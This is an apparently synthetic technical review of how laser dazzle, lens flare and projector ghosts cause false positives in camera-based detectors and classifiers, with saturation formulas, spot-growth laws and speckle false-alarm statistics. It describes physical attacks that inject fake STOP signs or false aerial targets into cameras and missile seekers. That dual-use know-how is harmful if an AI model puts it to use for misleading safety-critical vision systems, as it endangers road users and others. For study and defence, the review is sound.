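# False positives in camera-based image classifiers under laser dazzle and other hostile light

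## What a dazzled camera records, and what counts as a false positive

Laser dazzle is the temporary loss or corruption of a camera's image when laser light enters the lens, without lasting damage. The familiar result is a white patch that hides part of the scene. In cars, drones and alarm systems, software often analyzes the image before any person sees it. A corrupted image can cause a false positive, in which the software reports an object that is not there or mistakes one object for another. The sun, headlights and projectors can also cause false positives, because their light reaches the sensor through the same lens and leaves many of the same marks on the image.

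In an early experiment, described in *Assessment of laser-dazzling effects on TV cameras*, Durécu, Vasseur and colleagues (2007) pointed a black-and-white television camera at a set of geometrical shapes and shone a pulsed green laser into it. A program then searched the picture for one reference shape by comparing edges. The laser added so many edges to the picture that the program missed shapes that were there and also raised many false alarms where stray edges happened to resemble the reference.

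### The spot on the sensor

A distant laser reaches a camera as a nearly parallel beam, which the lens focuses to a spot. Light spreads as it passes the edge of the lens opening (diffraction), so even a flawless lens produces a small bright disc with faint rings around it. The pattern that a single point of light leaves on the sensor is called the point spread function. For an ideal round lens, the radius of the disc out to the first dark ring is 1.22 times the wavelength times the f-number (the focal length divided by the width of the lens opening).

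One example is the laboratory camera in *Learning to See Through Flare* (Peng, Gemar and colleagues, 2025), which presents an optical element that shields sensors from lasers. The camera's lens has a focal length of 11 cm and an opening of 11 mm, so its f-number is 10, and its pixels are 2.9 µm wide. For green light at 532 nm, the disc is about 13 µm across, or four to five pixels, and it receives most of the laser light that enters the opening. *Laser Safety Calculations for Imaging Sensors* (Ritt, 2019) adapts to cameras the calculations that engineers use to protect eyes from lasers. Its formula gives a peak irradiance (light power per unit area) in the spot of about 2.6 million times the irradiance at the lens, if the lens loses no light.

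A pixel turns arriving photons into electrons and stores them until the exposure ends. It can hold only a limited number, its full-well capacity. A pixel that has reached this limit is in saturation and records plain white whatever the scene. The irradiance that brings a pixel to this point follows from counting photons. Each photon carries an energy of h × c divided by the wavelength, where h is Planck's constant and c the speed of light. The pixel converts a certain share of the photons into electrons (its quantum efficiency), and it collects them over its own area for the length of the exposure. Setting the electrons it collects equal to the electrons it can hold gives:

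I_sat = (full-well electrons × h × c) / (wavelength × exposure time × pixel area × quantum efficiency)

Peng and colleagues and Ritt both use this formula. The camera above has a full-well capacity of 25,500 electrons, a quantum efficiency of 0.56 and an exposure time of 0.1 s. Filling one pixel therefore takes about 45,500 photons, each carrying 3.7 × 10⁻¹⁹ joules at 532 nm. Dividing their total energy by the exposure time and the pixel area of 8.4 µm² gives about 2 µW/cm² at the sensor. The lens concentrates the beam so strongly that the centre of the spot starts to saturate when the light at the front of the lens is below a millionth of a microwatt per square centimetre, roughly a hundred billion times weaker than direct sunlight.

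In use the threshold is even lower, because light from the scene has already partly filled each pixel. Automatic exposure usually aims for an average pixel value near half the maximum, so Ritt multiplies the formula by 0.5. Shorter exposures raise the threshold, and a pixel needs a hundred times as much irradiance to reach it at 1 ms as at 0.1 s.

Damaging a silicon sensor takes six to nine orders of magnitude more light than saturating it, according to Peng and colleagues. Ritt gives 10 to 100 kW/cm² at the sensor as the typical order of magnitude for damage from continuous beams. He calculates that one CMOS camera would be damaged before it saturated only if the exposure were shorter than a tenth of a trillionth of a second, whereas real exposures run from microseconds to tens of milliseconds. A laser can therefore turn an entire image white without damaging the camera, which then works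 normally a moment later.

### How the spot spreads

The white area soon outgrows the central disc, because the light in the surrounding rings also turns pixels white wherever it exceeds the saturation level. That light weakens on average as the inverse cube of distance from the centre, so an eightfold increase in laser power doubles the diameter of the white patch and quadruples its area. In general, the area is proportional to the laser power raised to the exponent two-thirds. Saturated pixels all record the same value, whether they received twice their capacity or a million times it, so a glow that fades smoothly in the optics becomes a flat disc in the image.

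Wang, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Fresnel Diffraction Model for Laser Dazzling Spots*, measured this growth on two CMOS sensors, the type in most current cameras, using a green laser and a 6 ms exposure. About 10⁻⁹ W/cm² at the lens saturated 10 to 30 pixels, and a thousand times more light saturated around 1,000. At 0.012 W/cm² for one sensor and 0.015 W/cm² for the other, almost the whole frame of 2048 by 2048 pixels turned white. The saturated area grew in proportion to laser power raised to an exponent of 0.73 on the first sensor and 0.66 on the second, compared with 0.64 in the team's diffraction simulation.

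The two-thirds rule underestimates the white area at the top of the range. Extrapolated from 1,000 pixels to 0.012 W/cm², it predicts about half a million white pixels, an eighth of the sensor, but the measured frame was nearly full. The difference is probably due to scattered light. Every glass surface is slightly rough and scatters a little of the beam sideways. In Ritt's model, with typical values for commercial lenses, this stray light falls off roughly as the 2.5th power of distance, more slowly than the diffraction rings, so it dominates far from the centre. Ritt checked the model against camera images at 24 laser powers for each wavelength. Diffraction alone gave the right size for small patches, while large ones matched the calculation for scatter.

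Light and charge also leak between neighbouring pixels (crosstalk). In CCD sensors, an older type used in Durécu's television camera, electrons from a full pixel can overflow along a column and draw a bright line through the picture. CMOS sensors produce other artifacts. One of Wang's two sensors showed "over-saturated" spots, which the team suspected came from the circuit that subtracts a reference reading from each pixel. In many CMOS cameras, very strong light corrupts that reference and leaves a dark spot in the middle of the white area. Many also expose their rows one after another (a rolling shutter), so a flickering light affects only some rows.

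### Flare, ghosts and automatic exposure

Some stray light lands away from the laser spot. Flare is the haze, streaks and displaced bright shapes that appear when light scatters and reflects inside a lens. The survey *Toward Flare-Free Images* (2023) describes streaks that radiate from the source, a surrounding glare, star-shaped bursts and ghost-like orbs. *Improving Lens Flare Removal with General-Purpose Pipeline and Multiple Light Sources Recovery* (Zhou, Liang and colleagues, 2023) attributes some flare to dust or wear on the front of the lens, which scatters light, and some to the internal glass surfaces, which reflect it. Coatings on the glass weaken the reflections but cannot remove them, and they work least well against very bright sources. Dirt, scratches, grease and a damaged windscreen add to the scatter. Two cameras of the same model can therefore give quite different pictures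 of the same laser if one lens is cleaner, which is a reason for caution with any result from a single laboratory camera. Laser light also interferes with itself, which breaks the stray light into bright and dark grains (speckle).

Ghosts matter most for false positives because they appear away from the light that causes them. A small part of the light bounces between the lens elements before it reaches the sensor, and each path leaves its own patch in the image. Man, Li and Gerdes (2020), in *GhostImage*, explain that a ghost takes the shape of the lens opening, so a six-sided opening produces hexagons. They moved a flashlight around in front of a camera and found that each ghost stayed on the line through the light source and the centre of the image, with its distance from the centre proportional to the source's. The source can even be outside the frame, so an operator may see a bright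 shape with no lamp near it.

A strong ghost can also look solid, replacing what lies behind it much as an opaque object would. This happens because a camera compresses the brightest values to fit the range of a screen before it outputs a picture. Zhou and colleagues show mathematically that, after this step, pixels are almost all flare where the flare is bright, while the scene comes through almost untouched where it is faint.

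Automatic exposure then darkens the rest of the picture, because the camera responds to a strong light by shortening its exposure or narrowing its aperture. Zhou and colleagues measured this with an iPhone 13 Pro over 100 images with and without a strong light source. The average exposure fell from 9.85 × 10⁻⁴ s to 7.52 × 10⁻⁵ s, a factor of 13. By the saturation formula, the shorter exposure raises the threshold by the same factor, so the white patch shrinks. The unlit parts of the scene also collect a thirteenth of the light they did before.

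Man and colleagues fitted a formula to the dimming they measured with a projector. The scene's brightness falls to a fraction E / (L + E) of its original value, where E is the ambient light and L is the light that the projector delivers to the camera. The scene keeps half its brightness when the two are equal and a tenth when L is nine times E. The same projector therefore dims a night scene far more than a sunlit one. The ghost dims by the same factor as the scene, but more projector light also brightens it directly, so it stands out more and more from its surroundings.

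### What the software does with the image

A classifier assigns one label from a fixed list to an image. An object detector finds objects in an image and gives each one a box, a label and a confidence score. Many systems first use a detector to cut out the regions of interest, then a classifier to label them.

A typical neural classifier computes one raw number for each class on its list, then uses a function called softmax to convert these numbers into scores that add up to 1. Softmax raises e to the power of each raw number and divides each result by their total. The classifier then picks the label with the highest score. If a classifier for three road signs computes raw numbers of 2, 0 and 0, its top score is 79%. If nothing in the image resembles any sign and the raw numbers are −8, −10 and −10, the top score is still 79%, because softmax depends only on the differences between the numbers.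 A high score therefore means that one label fits better than the others on the list, even if none of them fits well. Unless the designers add a class for "none of these" or a rule for rejecting poor matches, a classifier will label even a picture that saturation has turned entirely white.

A detector scores many candidate boxes and reports only those whose confidence score is above a threshold, so it can report nothing at all. Raising the threshold reduces false positives but increases misses, or false negatives, in which the detector fails to report an object that is present. Engineers normally choose the threshold using ordinary images. Glare can lower the scores of real objects and raise the scores of empty patches, in which case the threshold no longer gives the error rates the engineers expected.

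### Two kinds of false positive

In the first kind, the system reports an object where there is nothing. Man and colleagues used a projector to put a picture of a STOP sign into a ghost, and YOLOv3, a widely used object detector, reported a STOP sign in a scene that had none. They call this a creation attack. Ordinary lens flare can cause the same error without an attacker. When Zhou and colleagues ran YOLOv5, a later version of the detector, on pictures with flare, it reported reflections inside the lens as a car and a traffic light. In other pictures from the same test, it missed a chair and a motorcycle hidden by streaks of flare. These few examples show that flare can cause both errors, but they don't give a rate.

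In the second kind, a real object gets the wrong label. Man and colleagues call the deliberate version an alteration attack, and their examples are a STOP sign labeled as a YIELD sign and an intruder labeled as a bicycle. Each such mistake is both a miss for the true class and a false positive for the reported one. Which of the two does the harm depends on the use. When a car reads a STOP sign as YIELD, the miss is the danger, because the car may fail to stop. When an alarm reports a passing bicycle as an intruder, the false positive sends a guard out unnecessarily.

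The class list determines whether a wrong label falls into the second kind. *UAV-DETR* (2026), which presents a drone detector, includes a scene in which two drones and a bird are so far away that they look like similar dark specks. An older detector, Faster R-CNN, found neither drone and raised several false alarms. A newer one, VRF-DETR, did not flag the bird but reported a drone in a patch of atmospheric clutter. In a system that looks only for drones, a bird labeled "drone" counts only as a false positive, because birds are not one of the system's classes. Many benchmarks also count a second box on the same object, or a box too far from the object's true position, as a false positive, although the object is real.

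No laser was aimed at those drone cameras. Detectors make false positives on clear days, so an experiment on dazzle can blame the light only for errors beyond those the same software makes on the same scene without dazzle.

### Rates, and why rare targets change them

The false-positive rate is the share of cases without the target in which the system reports the target. Precision is the share of the system's reports that are correct. Readers often confuse the two, but when targets are rare, a system can have a low false-positive rate and still have low precision.

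Suppose a camera records 10,000 empty frames and 10 frames with a real target, and the system finds all 10. With a false-positive rate of 0.1%, it also makes 10 false reports, so its precision, the share of its reports that are correct, is 50%. With a rate of 5%, it makes 500 false reports, and its precision is about 2%. In a laboratory test on 1,000 frames with a target and 1,000 without, the system with the 5% rate finds all 1,000 targets and makes 50 false reports, so its precision is 95%. Its software and false-positive rate are the same as in service, but the test has 100 times as many targets and a tenth as many empty frames.

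A camera running at 30 frames a second records ten thousand frames in less than six minutes, so even a false-positive rate of 0.1% means nearly two false reports a minute. Designers often require a detection to persist over several frames before the system acts on it, which removes errors that come and go at random. A ghost from a steady lamp passes this filter easily because it persists from frame to frame, and it may stay in the same place for as long as the lamp shines.

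Papers on detectors seldom give a false-positive rate, because it requires a count of the cases in which the system correctly reported nothing. An image can hold a box of any size at any place, so there is no natural number of such cases. *What Limits Thermal Infrared Drone Detection?* (2026), a benchmark study of heat-sensing cameras, instead uses the share of real drones that the detector missed and the share of its reports that were false. The second figure is 1 minus precision, so it depends on how many drones the test images contain, and two studies with different mixes of images can report very different values for the same detector. When each whole frame counts as one case, as in the example above, the false-positive rate is well defined and is safer to apply to a different setting.

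### Attack success is a different quantity

Much of the evidence on hostile light is reported as an attack success rate, the share of attacked images on which the output is wrong in the way the attacker wanted. This rate has a different denominator from a false-positive rate, though the two look alike and often appear in the same kind of table. For their main traffic-sign tests, Man and colleagues projected an image of a chosen sign into the camera and gave the classifier only the part of the picture that contained the ghost. They counted a success when the label matched the chosen sign. Every image in the calculation was therefore an attacked one. A false-positive rate would also need the frames in which no one was attacking, which for most cameras are nearly all of them.

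An attack success rate can be converted into an overall false-positive rate if two other numbers are known. If every successful attack produces a false report, the overall rate is a × s + (1 − a) × b, where a is the share of target-free frames under attack, s is the attack success rate and b is the false-positive rate in ordinary frames. Suppose s is 90% and b is 0.1%. The overall rate is then 0.109% if an attacker lights one target-free frame in 10,000, and 90% if the attacker lights all of them. Experiments can measure s but not a, which depends on how often people attempt attacks.

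An attack's success rate differs from the false positive rate it causes. An attacker who wants YIELD and gets MERGE has failed, but the system has still made a false positive for MERGE. An attacker who makes a STOP sign vanish has succeeded, but has caused a miss and possibly no false positive. Classifiers also make errors when no one is attacking them. The traffic-sign classifier that Man and colleagues attacked had an accuracy of 96% on its own test images, so it mislabeled about 4% of them with no projector running.

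## Edge and template matching under laser dazzle, from 2004

Defence laboratories first studied laser dazzle as a way of hiding things. According to *Laser dazzling of focal plane array cameras* (Schleijpen, van den Heuvel and colleagues, 2007), laser countermeasures against infrared cameras "aim to saturate the full camera image". A completely white image shows nothing to an operator or a program, so on this view dazzle can cause misses but hardly any false positives. Researchers therefore measured its strength by how much of the image it spoiled. They noticed false alarms only when some of them ran a recognition program on the camera's images.

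### Counting white pixels

Hueber, Moeglin and colleagues (2004), in *Laser-induced optronic countermeasure against charge-coupled devices*, tested a visible-light silicon sensor. They varied the laser energy per unit area by a factor of more than 2,000 and recorded how many pixels the laser affected and how much contrast the picture lost. Exposure time had the largest effect on blooming, the spread of excess charge from full pixels into their neighbours. Automatic gain control had no measurable effect on the number of affected pixels, as expected, because gain amplifies the signal after a pixel has collected its charge and cannot empty a full pixel. Contrast fell by up to 50% even when the laser was outside the camera's field of view.

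Schleijpen's group used a simpler measure: they counted the overexposed (white) pixels and calculated the diameter of a disc with the same number of pixels. If N pixels are white, the disc is 2 × √(N/π) pixels wide. For example, the roughly 1,000 white pixels that Wang and colleagues recorded at a millionth of a watt per square centimetre make a disc about 36 pixels wide. With that team's 35 mm lens and 6.5 µm pixels, the disc covers 0.38 degrees, or 66 cm of the scene at a distance of 100 m.

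The diameter of the white area grows with the cube root of the laser's irradiance. This follows from the inverse-cube fall of the diffracted light around the spot. With I₀ for the laser's irradiance at the lens and I_sat for the saturation level, the law is:

diameter ∝ (I₀ / I_sat)^(1/3)

The 2025 paper *Invisible CMOS Camera Dazzling for Conducting Adversarial Attacks on Deep Neural Networks* gives the law in this form. Under it, a laser that whitens a tenth of the frame's width must be a thousand times stronger to whiten all of it. Schleijpen's group derived their own expression from the point spread function. It explained three experiments with mid-infrared lasers, regardless of the camera's read-out mechanism, and let the group estimate the power needed to saturate a complete sensor.

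The law works best in weak light. Wang and colleagues, reviewing the 2007 infrared tests, note that the exponent for the spot's radius rose from 1/3 towards 1/2 at high irradiance, and that nobody had explained why. Benoist and Schleijpen (2014), in *Modeling of the over-exposed pixel area of CCD cameras*, found the same pattern with a continuous green laser. Their model predicted the white area accurately at low irradiance, but at higher power the spot grew faster than predicted, probably because of scatter inside the camera. Adding a simple scatter formula brought the model close to the measurements. In Ritt's model, stray light falls off with roughly the 2.5th power of distance. That would give an exponent of 0.4, so a spot ten times as wide would need only about 300 times the light.

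The 2024 CMOS measurements are consistent with this. Wang and colleagues' exponents describe area, so halving them gives the exponents for diameter. Their simulation gives 0.32, close to a third, which means that ten times the diameter takes about 1,300 times the light. The sensor lit from the back gives 0.33, or about 1,100 times the light, and the one lit from the front gives 0.365, or only about 550 times. Wang and colleagues suspect that the front-lit sensor scatters more of the beam because it has metal wiring in front of its light-sensitive layer.

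The law can also fail for very short pulses. *Laser dazzling of focal plane array cameras* (Schleijpen, Dimmeler and colleagues, 2007), a second paper with the same title, discussed infrared detectors whose response to short, high-energy pulses was no longer proportional to the light.

Even where the law holds, a count of white pixels measures only how much of the picture is lost. The 50% loss of contrast with the laser out of view shows that the rest of the picture can degrade too, and lower contrast gives a recognition program fainter edges.

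### How stray light comes to resemble a letter

Durécu and colleagues replaced the pixel count with a recognition task, in which a program had to find which of the capital letters N, H, E, U and V matched a reference symbol. They varied the energy and repetition rate of the laser pulses and the position of the letters relative to the laser spot. The program worked in two steps, and dazzle interfered with both.

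The algorithm first made a map of edges by comparing each pixel with its neighbours and marking the places where the brightness changed sharply. In a clean picture of a letter on a plain background, the marks mostly trace the letter's outline. The laser adds an edge at the rim of the white patch, where the grey of the scene jumps to full white. Diffraction rings, speckle and the bright column that overflows from a full CCD pixel can add more. The map doesn't record what caused an edge, so one made by stray light looks the same as the edge of a printed letter.

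The program then compared the reference symbol with the areas of the map that had a similar form and computed a correlation for each. In its usual normalised form, this score is 1 for a perfect match and about 0 for an unrelated pattern. For a map in which each pixel either is or is not an edge, the formula is:

score = (n × a − t × s) / √(t × (n − t) × s × (n − s))

Here n is the number of pixels in the area, t the number of edge pixels in the reference symbol, s the number of edge pixels in the picture and a the number that coincide.

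Suppose the area has 400 pixels and the symbol has 60 edge pixels. A clean copy of the letter scores 1. If the white patch wipes out half of the letter's outline and stray light adds 60 edge pixels in the wrong places, the real letter scores 0.28. In another area with no letter, 80 stray edge pixels happen to cover 40 of the symbol's 60, and that area scores 0.49. A threshold of 0.4 now produces one miss and one false positive. No threshold fixes both errors, because any value low enough to accept the real letter also accepts the empty area.

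An overlap of 40 pixels is more likely than it may sound, even though 80 edge pixels scattered at random would cover only 12 of the symbol's 60 on average. A television picture has several hundred thousand positions where a match could occur, and stray edges are not scattered at random. The bright column in a dazzled CCD picture has two long parallel sides, like the upright strokes of N, H, E and U. This probably explains part of the resemblance that Durécu and colleagues saw, though the effect would be weaker for other symbols and for CMOS cameras, which do not produce such columns.

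In 2009 Durécu, Vasseur and Bourdon returned to the question with Fourier descriptors. This method treats the outline of a shape as a repeating signal and splits it into slow components, which describe the overall form, and fast ones, which describe corners and small notches. A program can then compare two shapes through a short list of numbers instead of pixel by pixel. One advantage over correlation is that a stray speck has its own outline and need not disturb the letter beside it. But the method needs a complete outline. If the white patch touches a letter, the two merge into one shape whose outline resembles neither.

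### The search for a common measure

In *Analysis and quantification of laser-dazzling effects on IR focal plane arrays*, Hueber, Vincent and colleagues (2010) complained that studies scored dazzle by such different criteria that nobody could compare their results. They tested an indium antimonide sensor, a type common in thermal imagers, with very short pulses of mid-infrared light.

As the irradiance increased, the sensor's pixels went through four stages. Their output rose in proportion to the light, then logarithmically, then fell, and finally kept a permanent offset. The third stage can create false edges, because the spot gains a second rim inside the first if its brightest part comes out darker than the area around it. The fourth stage is lasting damage, not dazzle.

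Hueber's team scored whole images by running an edge detector on the picture with and without the laser and correlating the edges of each target in the two versions. This measures how much of a known target survives, but it cannot show whether something that looks like the target has appeared in an empty part of the picture.

A laser-protection group at the Fraunhofer IOSB institute in Germany then compared several measures in work published in 2015 and 2017. They adapted Durécu's method but replaced the letters with equilateral triangles, each pointing up, down, left or right. The triangles stood on rings at 1 to 5 degrees from the laser, on a board about 5 m from the camera. A correlation program had to find each triangle and identify its direction, using templates cut from undazzled pictures. For an unprotected camera, the results depended mainly on how far a triangle was from the laser.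 The size of the triangles made little difference, and in the earlier tests neither did their contrast.

The group also compared the size of the area where the program failed to read triangles with the number of white pixels in the same pictures. They first counted a ring of triangles as lost when the program read fewer than 75% of them correctly. By that standard, the lost area differed from the white pixel count for three of the four laser colours. With a 50% threshold, the two measures agreed well for those three. The program stopped reading triangles roughly where the picture turned white.

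The program sometimes found a triangle where the board had none, but the researchers dismissed every such result, so the experiment could not test whether dazzle only hides things. They were rating devices that protect cameras from lasers, and the share of triangles still readable is a sensible measure for that purpose. However, it leaves out false detections, the error that Durécu and colleagues had reported.

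Their third measure, the structural similarity index, compares the local brightness, contrast and structure of an image with those of a clean copy. The index fell as the laser grew stronger, but rose slightly again when almost the whole frame was white, because the clean image was a bright board with a few dark triangles, which is not very different from a blank white frame. An almost entirely white image could therefore score higher than a partly dazzled one. The group concluded that the index needs a scene with plenty of structure.

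Real scenes may also change the dazzle itself. Muller, Bruder and Merlat (2024), in *Laser in-band IR countermeasures and assessment of dazzling effects*, dazzled an infrared imager and found that the contours and contrast of the scene mattered a great deal. The imager entered a nonlinear regime and switched into a self-protection mode. This seems to contradict the Fraunhofer results on triangle contrast, but the tests were very different. The Fraunhofer cameras worked in visible light and were pointed at a plain board, and in the 2015 tests the exposure time was fixed, so the cameras could do little to adjust to the scene.

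### Home-on-jam and deliberate false targets

Some laboratories have since set out to produce false positives on purpose. Aircraft can defend themselves against heat-seeking missiles by aiming a laser at the seeker, the infrared camera that guides the missile. A plain dazzle spot may hide the aircraft, but because the laser is on the aircraft, the missile can steer at the spot and still hit the aircraft. Engineers call this problem home-on-jam.

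Lewis, Borghgraef and Vandewal (2023), in *The disruptive impact of dynamic laser dazzling on template matching algorithms*, proposed deceiving the seeker with false targets instead of covering the real one. They lit a thermal imager with an infrared laser within the imager's waveband and projected silhouettes of aerial targets at the laser spot's position in the image. A template-matching program that allows for changes in size then compared the pictures with its templates. Using several silhouettes and varying the beam in space and time gave results the team calls promising.

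The stray edges in Durécu's 2007 experiment resembled a letter by accident, whereas these silhouettes had the right shape from the start, so the program had much less basis for rejecting them. A program that allows for size also makes more comparisons at each position, which gives any bright shape more chances to match. However, the similarity to a template that Lewis and colleagues measured is not enough to lead a seeker astray, because a seeker follows a target over many frames. A silhouette at the laser spot also lies in the same direction as the aircraft, so steering at it would not take the missile far off course. Any benefit would have to come from the number of false targets and the way they change.

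### A carbon dioxide laser against a thermal camera

Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2024) returned to edges and correlation in *Dazzling Evaluation of the Impact of a High-Repetition-Rate CO2 Pulsed Laser*, using an uncooled thermal camera of 400 by 300 pixels, 50.8 m from the laser. Their edge detector is a variant of the standard Canny method. It blurs the picture slightly, measures how fast the brightness changes at each pixel and thins every edge to a line. It then discards short or faint edges and sorts the rest by how sharply they bend, keeping the weaker ones only where they touch a stronger one. These rules remove noise, which mostly produces short, faint edges. The rim of a dazzle spot is long and its brightness changes steeply, so it can pass the same tests as the outline of a real object.

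The matching program slid a template of the target over the dazzled image and reported the position with the highest correlation. It therefore always reported a match, just as a classifier without a "none of these" class always assigns a label. If dazzle ruins the match at the real target, the highest correlation is somewhere else, and the program produces both a miss and a false positive.

Recognition failed at a laser power of 0.4 mW for a target 1.1 m from the centre of the laser spot, and at 1.5 mW for one 1.7 m from it. The white patch grows with power and reaches the nearer target first. Zheng and colleagues instead attribute the difference to the beam scattering and weakening over distance, but both distances are measured across the scene, from the spot to the target. The cube-root law predicts that the farther target needs 3.7 times the power, and the reported figures give 3.75. The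 close match is partly luck. The team tested no power levels between 0.14 and 0.37 mW or between 0.37 and 1.6 mW, so the true ratio could be anything from 1 to about 11.

The paper's counts of dazzled pixels are harder to accept. At the highest power they are 123,792 and 127,443, but the sensor has only 120,000 pixels. Over the whole experiment, the power rose about 25,000-fold and the count only 12-fold. The two-thirds rule for area would give an increase of about 850-fold. Either the count includes unsaturated pixels or there was a counting error.

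The criterion for success is also loose. Zheng and colleagues called the dazzle successful when the best correlation fell to 0.467 or below for a target near the laser spot and 0.542 or below for one farther away. They chose both values by judging the recognition results themselves. At a score of 0.5, the program still recognises the near target but has lost the far one. In a separate test on a camera that the laser had permanently damaged, leaving a quarter of its picture black, the same procedure gave limits of 0.449 and 0.481. An operator therefore cannot tell from a low correlation whether a camera is dazzled or broken. The team expects its method to work for continuous lasers too, because they also fill pixels, but some infrared detectors respond unusually to short pulses, which is a reason to test that first.

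Zheng and colleagues conclude that the laser produced "a considerable quantity of false edge information" and that this seriously harmed recognition, which agrees with what Durécu and colleagues had found 17 years earlier with a different laser and type of camera. But they do not count the false edges or the resulting wrong matches. They give thresholds for when the program loses a target that is present, but do not estimate how often it would report one in an empty scene.

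## Calculating false alarms caused by stray laser light

Pavlov and Rezunkov (2020) calculated how often stray laser light would cause false alarms in an infrared camera used to detect targets so distant that they appear as points. Apart from their follow-up, this appears to be the only published calculation of a false-positive rate from measured laser interference.

A camera of this kind compares each pixel's voltage with a threshold and reports a target wherever the voltage is higher. It does not match shapes or sort targets into classes, so scattered laser light causes a false positive whenever it raises an empty pixel's voltage above the threshold.

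The prototype had a hooded mirror objective and a cooled sensor of 128 by 128 pixels. Pavlov and Rezunkov subtracted an image of the laboratory background from each frame, which left the laser light and at most 0.002 V of electronic noise. A target gave at least 0.04 V, 20 times the noise. They set the threshold at 0.012 V, for a false-alarm probability of 0.001 without the laser. That threshold is six times the noise, so if the noise followed a normal distribution, the probability would be closer to one in a billion.

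### Why speckle has bright grains

Laser light that scatters off slightly rough surfaces in a lens reaches each pixel by many paths. The waves arrive out of step, so they reinforce each other at some points and cancel at others. This produces speckle, a pattern of bright and dark grains.

Each wave can be drawn as an arrow whose direction shows its phase. Adding many arrows with random directions gives a random walk on a plane, and the brightness is the square of the distance from start to finish. The horizontal and vertical parts of the walk are each a sum of many small independent steps, so each follows a bell curve centred on zero. The brightness is the sum of their squares, which follows a negative exponential distribution, so the share of points brighter than k times the mean is e^(−k).

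In such a pattern, 63% of the points are darker than the mean, and a few are much brighter. About 0.67% exceed five times the mean. A bell curve with the same mean and standard deviation would put only 0.003% above that level, about 200 times fewer. A threshold that looks safe by the bell curve can therefore let many bright grains through.

The expected brightness of the brightest grain also depends on the number of independent grains, N. It is the mean multiplied by about ln N + 0.58, according to the supplement to *Non-invasive super-resolution imaging through scattering media using highly nonlinear labels* (2025). If each of the 16,384 pixels in the prototype held its own grain, the brightest would be about ten times the mean, compared with about five times for a bell curve.

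Real cameras usually record milder speckle, because several independent patterns overlap and partly average out. Each of the two polarisations of light makes its own pattern, and so do wavelengths that differ enough. Tsui, Mochrie and Berman, in *Statistical Analysis of X-ray Speckle at the NSLS*, describe the sum of M equally strong patterns with a gamma distribution. Its standard deviation is the mean divided by √M, so the picture is more even when M is larger. The three researchers shone X-rays through an aerogel, a very light porous solid, and fitted M to the pixel brightnesses without requiring a whole number. The best values were about 6 in one part of the picture and 11 in another. The fitted curve peaked at a slightly higher brightness than the data but otherwise described them well.

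*Noise in laser speckle correlation and imaging techniques* (2010) explains that a pixel much larger than a speckle grain averages over several grains, which moves the readings away from the exponential law. If the grains are at least as large as the pixels, the readings approach that law, but neighbouring pixels tend to be bright together. Grains in a camera are roughly as wide as the lens's diffraction disc. They would span four or five pixels in the laboratory camera of Peng and colleagues, which has a narrow f/10 lens, and slightly less than one pixel with an f/2 lens on the same sensor.

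Pavlov and Rezunkov found M between 1 and 3 when the laser was in the camera's field of view, and between 3 and several tens when it was outside. Light from outside the view reaches the sensor only after several reflections, which make it less coherent. M also depended on the laser. At one angle outside the view, it was 4.20 for a highly coherent beam and 9.61 for a much less coherent one. Some of these recordings come from Egorov, Asanov and colleagues (2012), who found in *Statistical characteristics of the speckle images of a scattered laser beam* that the speckle followed the ideal random-wave statistics only when the laser shone in at a small angle.

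Even an M near 10 leaves a clear excess of bright pixels. If an engineer assumes a bell curve and sets the threshold 3.09 standard deviations above the mean, the expected false-alarm probability is 0.001. With gamma-distributed interference, the actual probability is 0.006 for an M of 9.61, 0.012 for an M of 2.19 and 0.017 for an M of 1. Designers of laser rangefinders know a similar problem. *Modeling false alarm rate and related characteristics* (Huntington, Williams and Lee, 2018) analyses the error from assuming a bell curve for the amplification in a sensitive light detector. Suppressing false alarms requires a threshold far out in the tail, where the true distribution differs from the bell curve.

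### The Neyman–Pearson rule

The usual rule for choosing a threshold in target detection comes from *On the Problem of the most Efficient Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (Neyman and Pearson, 1933). A test can reject a true hypothesis or accept a false one, and Neyman and Pearson observed that "these two sources of error can rarely be eliminated completely". They compared the choice between the errors to a court deciding whether it is worse to convict the innocent or acquit the guilty. There is no mathematical way to decide which error is worse, but once someone has fixed the acceptable rate of one, we can calculate which test minimizes the other.

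For a camera, the hypothesis is that a pixel contains no target, and rejecting it wrongly is a false alarm. The designer fixes the false-alarm probability, say at 0.001. Many tests have that probability, and the rule is to use the one that detects the most targets. Neyman and Pearson proved that this test divides the likelihood of each reading with a target present by its likelihood without one, and reports a target when the ratio exceeds a constant. The designer adjusts the constant until the false-alarm probability reaches the chosen value.

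If a target adds a fixed voltage to Gaussian noise, the likelihood ratio rises steadily with the reading, so the best test is a voltage threshold. Pavlov and Rezunkov prefer this rule because it does not require knowing how common targets are. However, it does not control precision, which can be poor when targets are rare. It also controls false alarms only for the distribution of empty pixels that the designer assumed. A laser changes that distribution, but a threshold set without laser light does not adjust to the change.

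### From a histogram to a rate

The false-alarm probability is the area under the distribution of empty-pixel voltages to the right of the threshold. For the gamma distribution with mean U and shape M, the height of the curve at voltage u is:

p(u) = (M / U)^M × u^(M−1) × e^(−M×u/U) / Γ(M)

Γ(M) is a constant that makes the total area under the curve 1. M sets the curve's shape and is calculated from two measured quantities as M = (U / standard deviation)². For most values of M, a computer has to find the area above a threshold U_th, but two cases have simple formulas. If M is 1, the area is e^(−U_th/U). If M is 2, it is (1 + 2t) × e^(−2t), where t is U_th / U.

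Pavlov and Rezunkov measured the mean and standard deviation with a hydrogen fluoride (HF) laser and a carbon monoxide (CO) laser, both infrared and in the camera's view. They calculated the false-alarm probability at 0.012 V from the gamma distribution and a bell curve. The last column below gives the bell-curve rate recalculated from the listed mean and standard deviation.

| Laser | Mean U (V) | Standard deviation (V) | M | Gamma, as published | Bell curve, as published | Bell curve, recalculated |
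|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HF | 0.0037 | 0.0025 | 2.19 | 0.0094 | 0.00000144 | 0.00045 |
| HF | 0.0073 | 0.0055 | 1.76 | 0.167 | 0.113 | 0.196 |
| HF | 0.0954 | 0.0555 | 2.95 | 0.993 | 0.983 | 0.933 |
| CO | 0.0297 | 0.0207 | 2.05 | 0.887 | 0.812 | 0.804 |
| CO | 0.0934 | 0.0678 | 1.90 | 0.968 | 0.955 | 0.885 |

In the first row, the average interference is less than a third of the threshold, but almost 1% of empty pixels still exceed the threshold. Doubling the average raises this rate 18-fold, to about 17%. In the third row, nearly every pixel exceeds the threshold, so the camera's reports carry almost no information.

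These rates are per pixel. In a frame of 16,384 pixels, the first row corresponds to about 150 false detections and the second to about 2,700, compared with 16 at the intended rate of 0.001. Real systems would raise fewer alarms because they would merge neighbouring bright pixels into one report. The rates leave out the white area around the laser spot, because Pavlov and Rezunkov excluded saturated pixels when they fitted their histograms.

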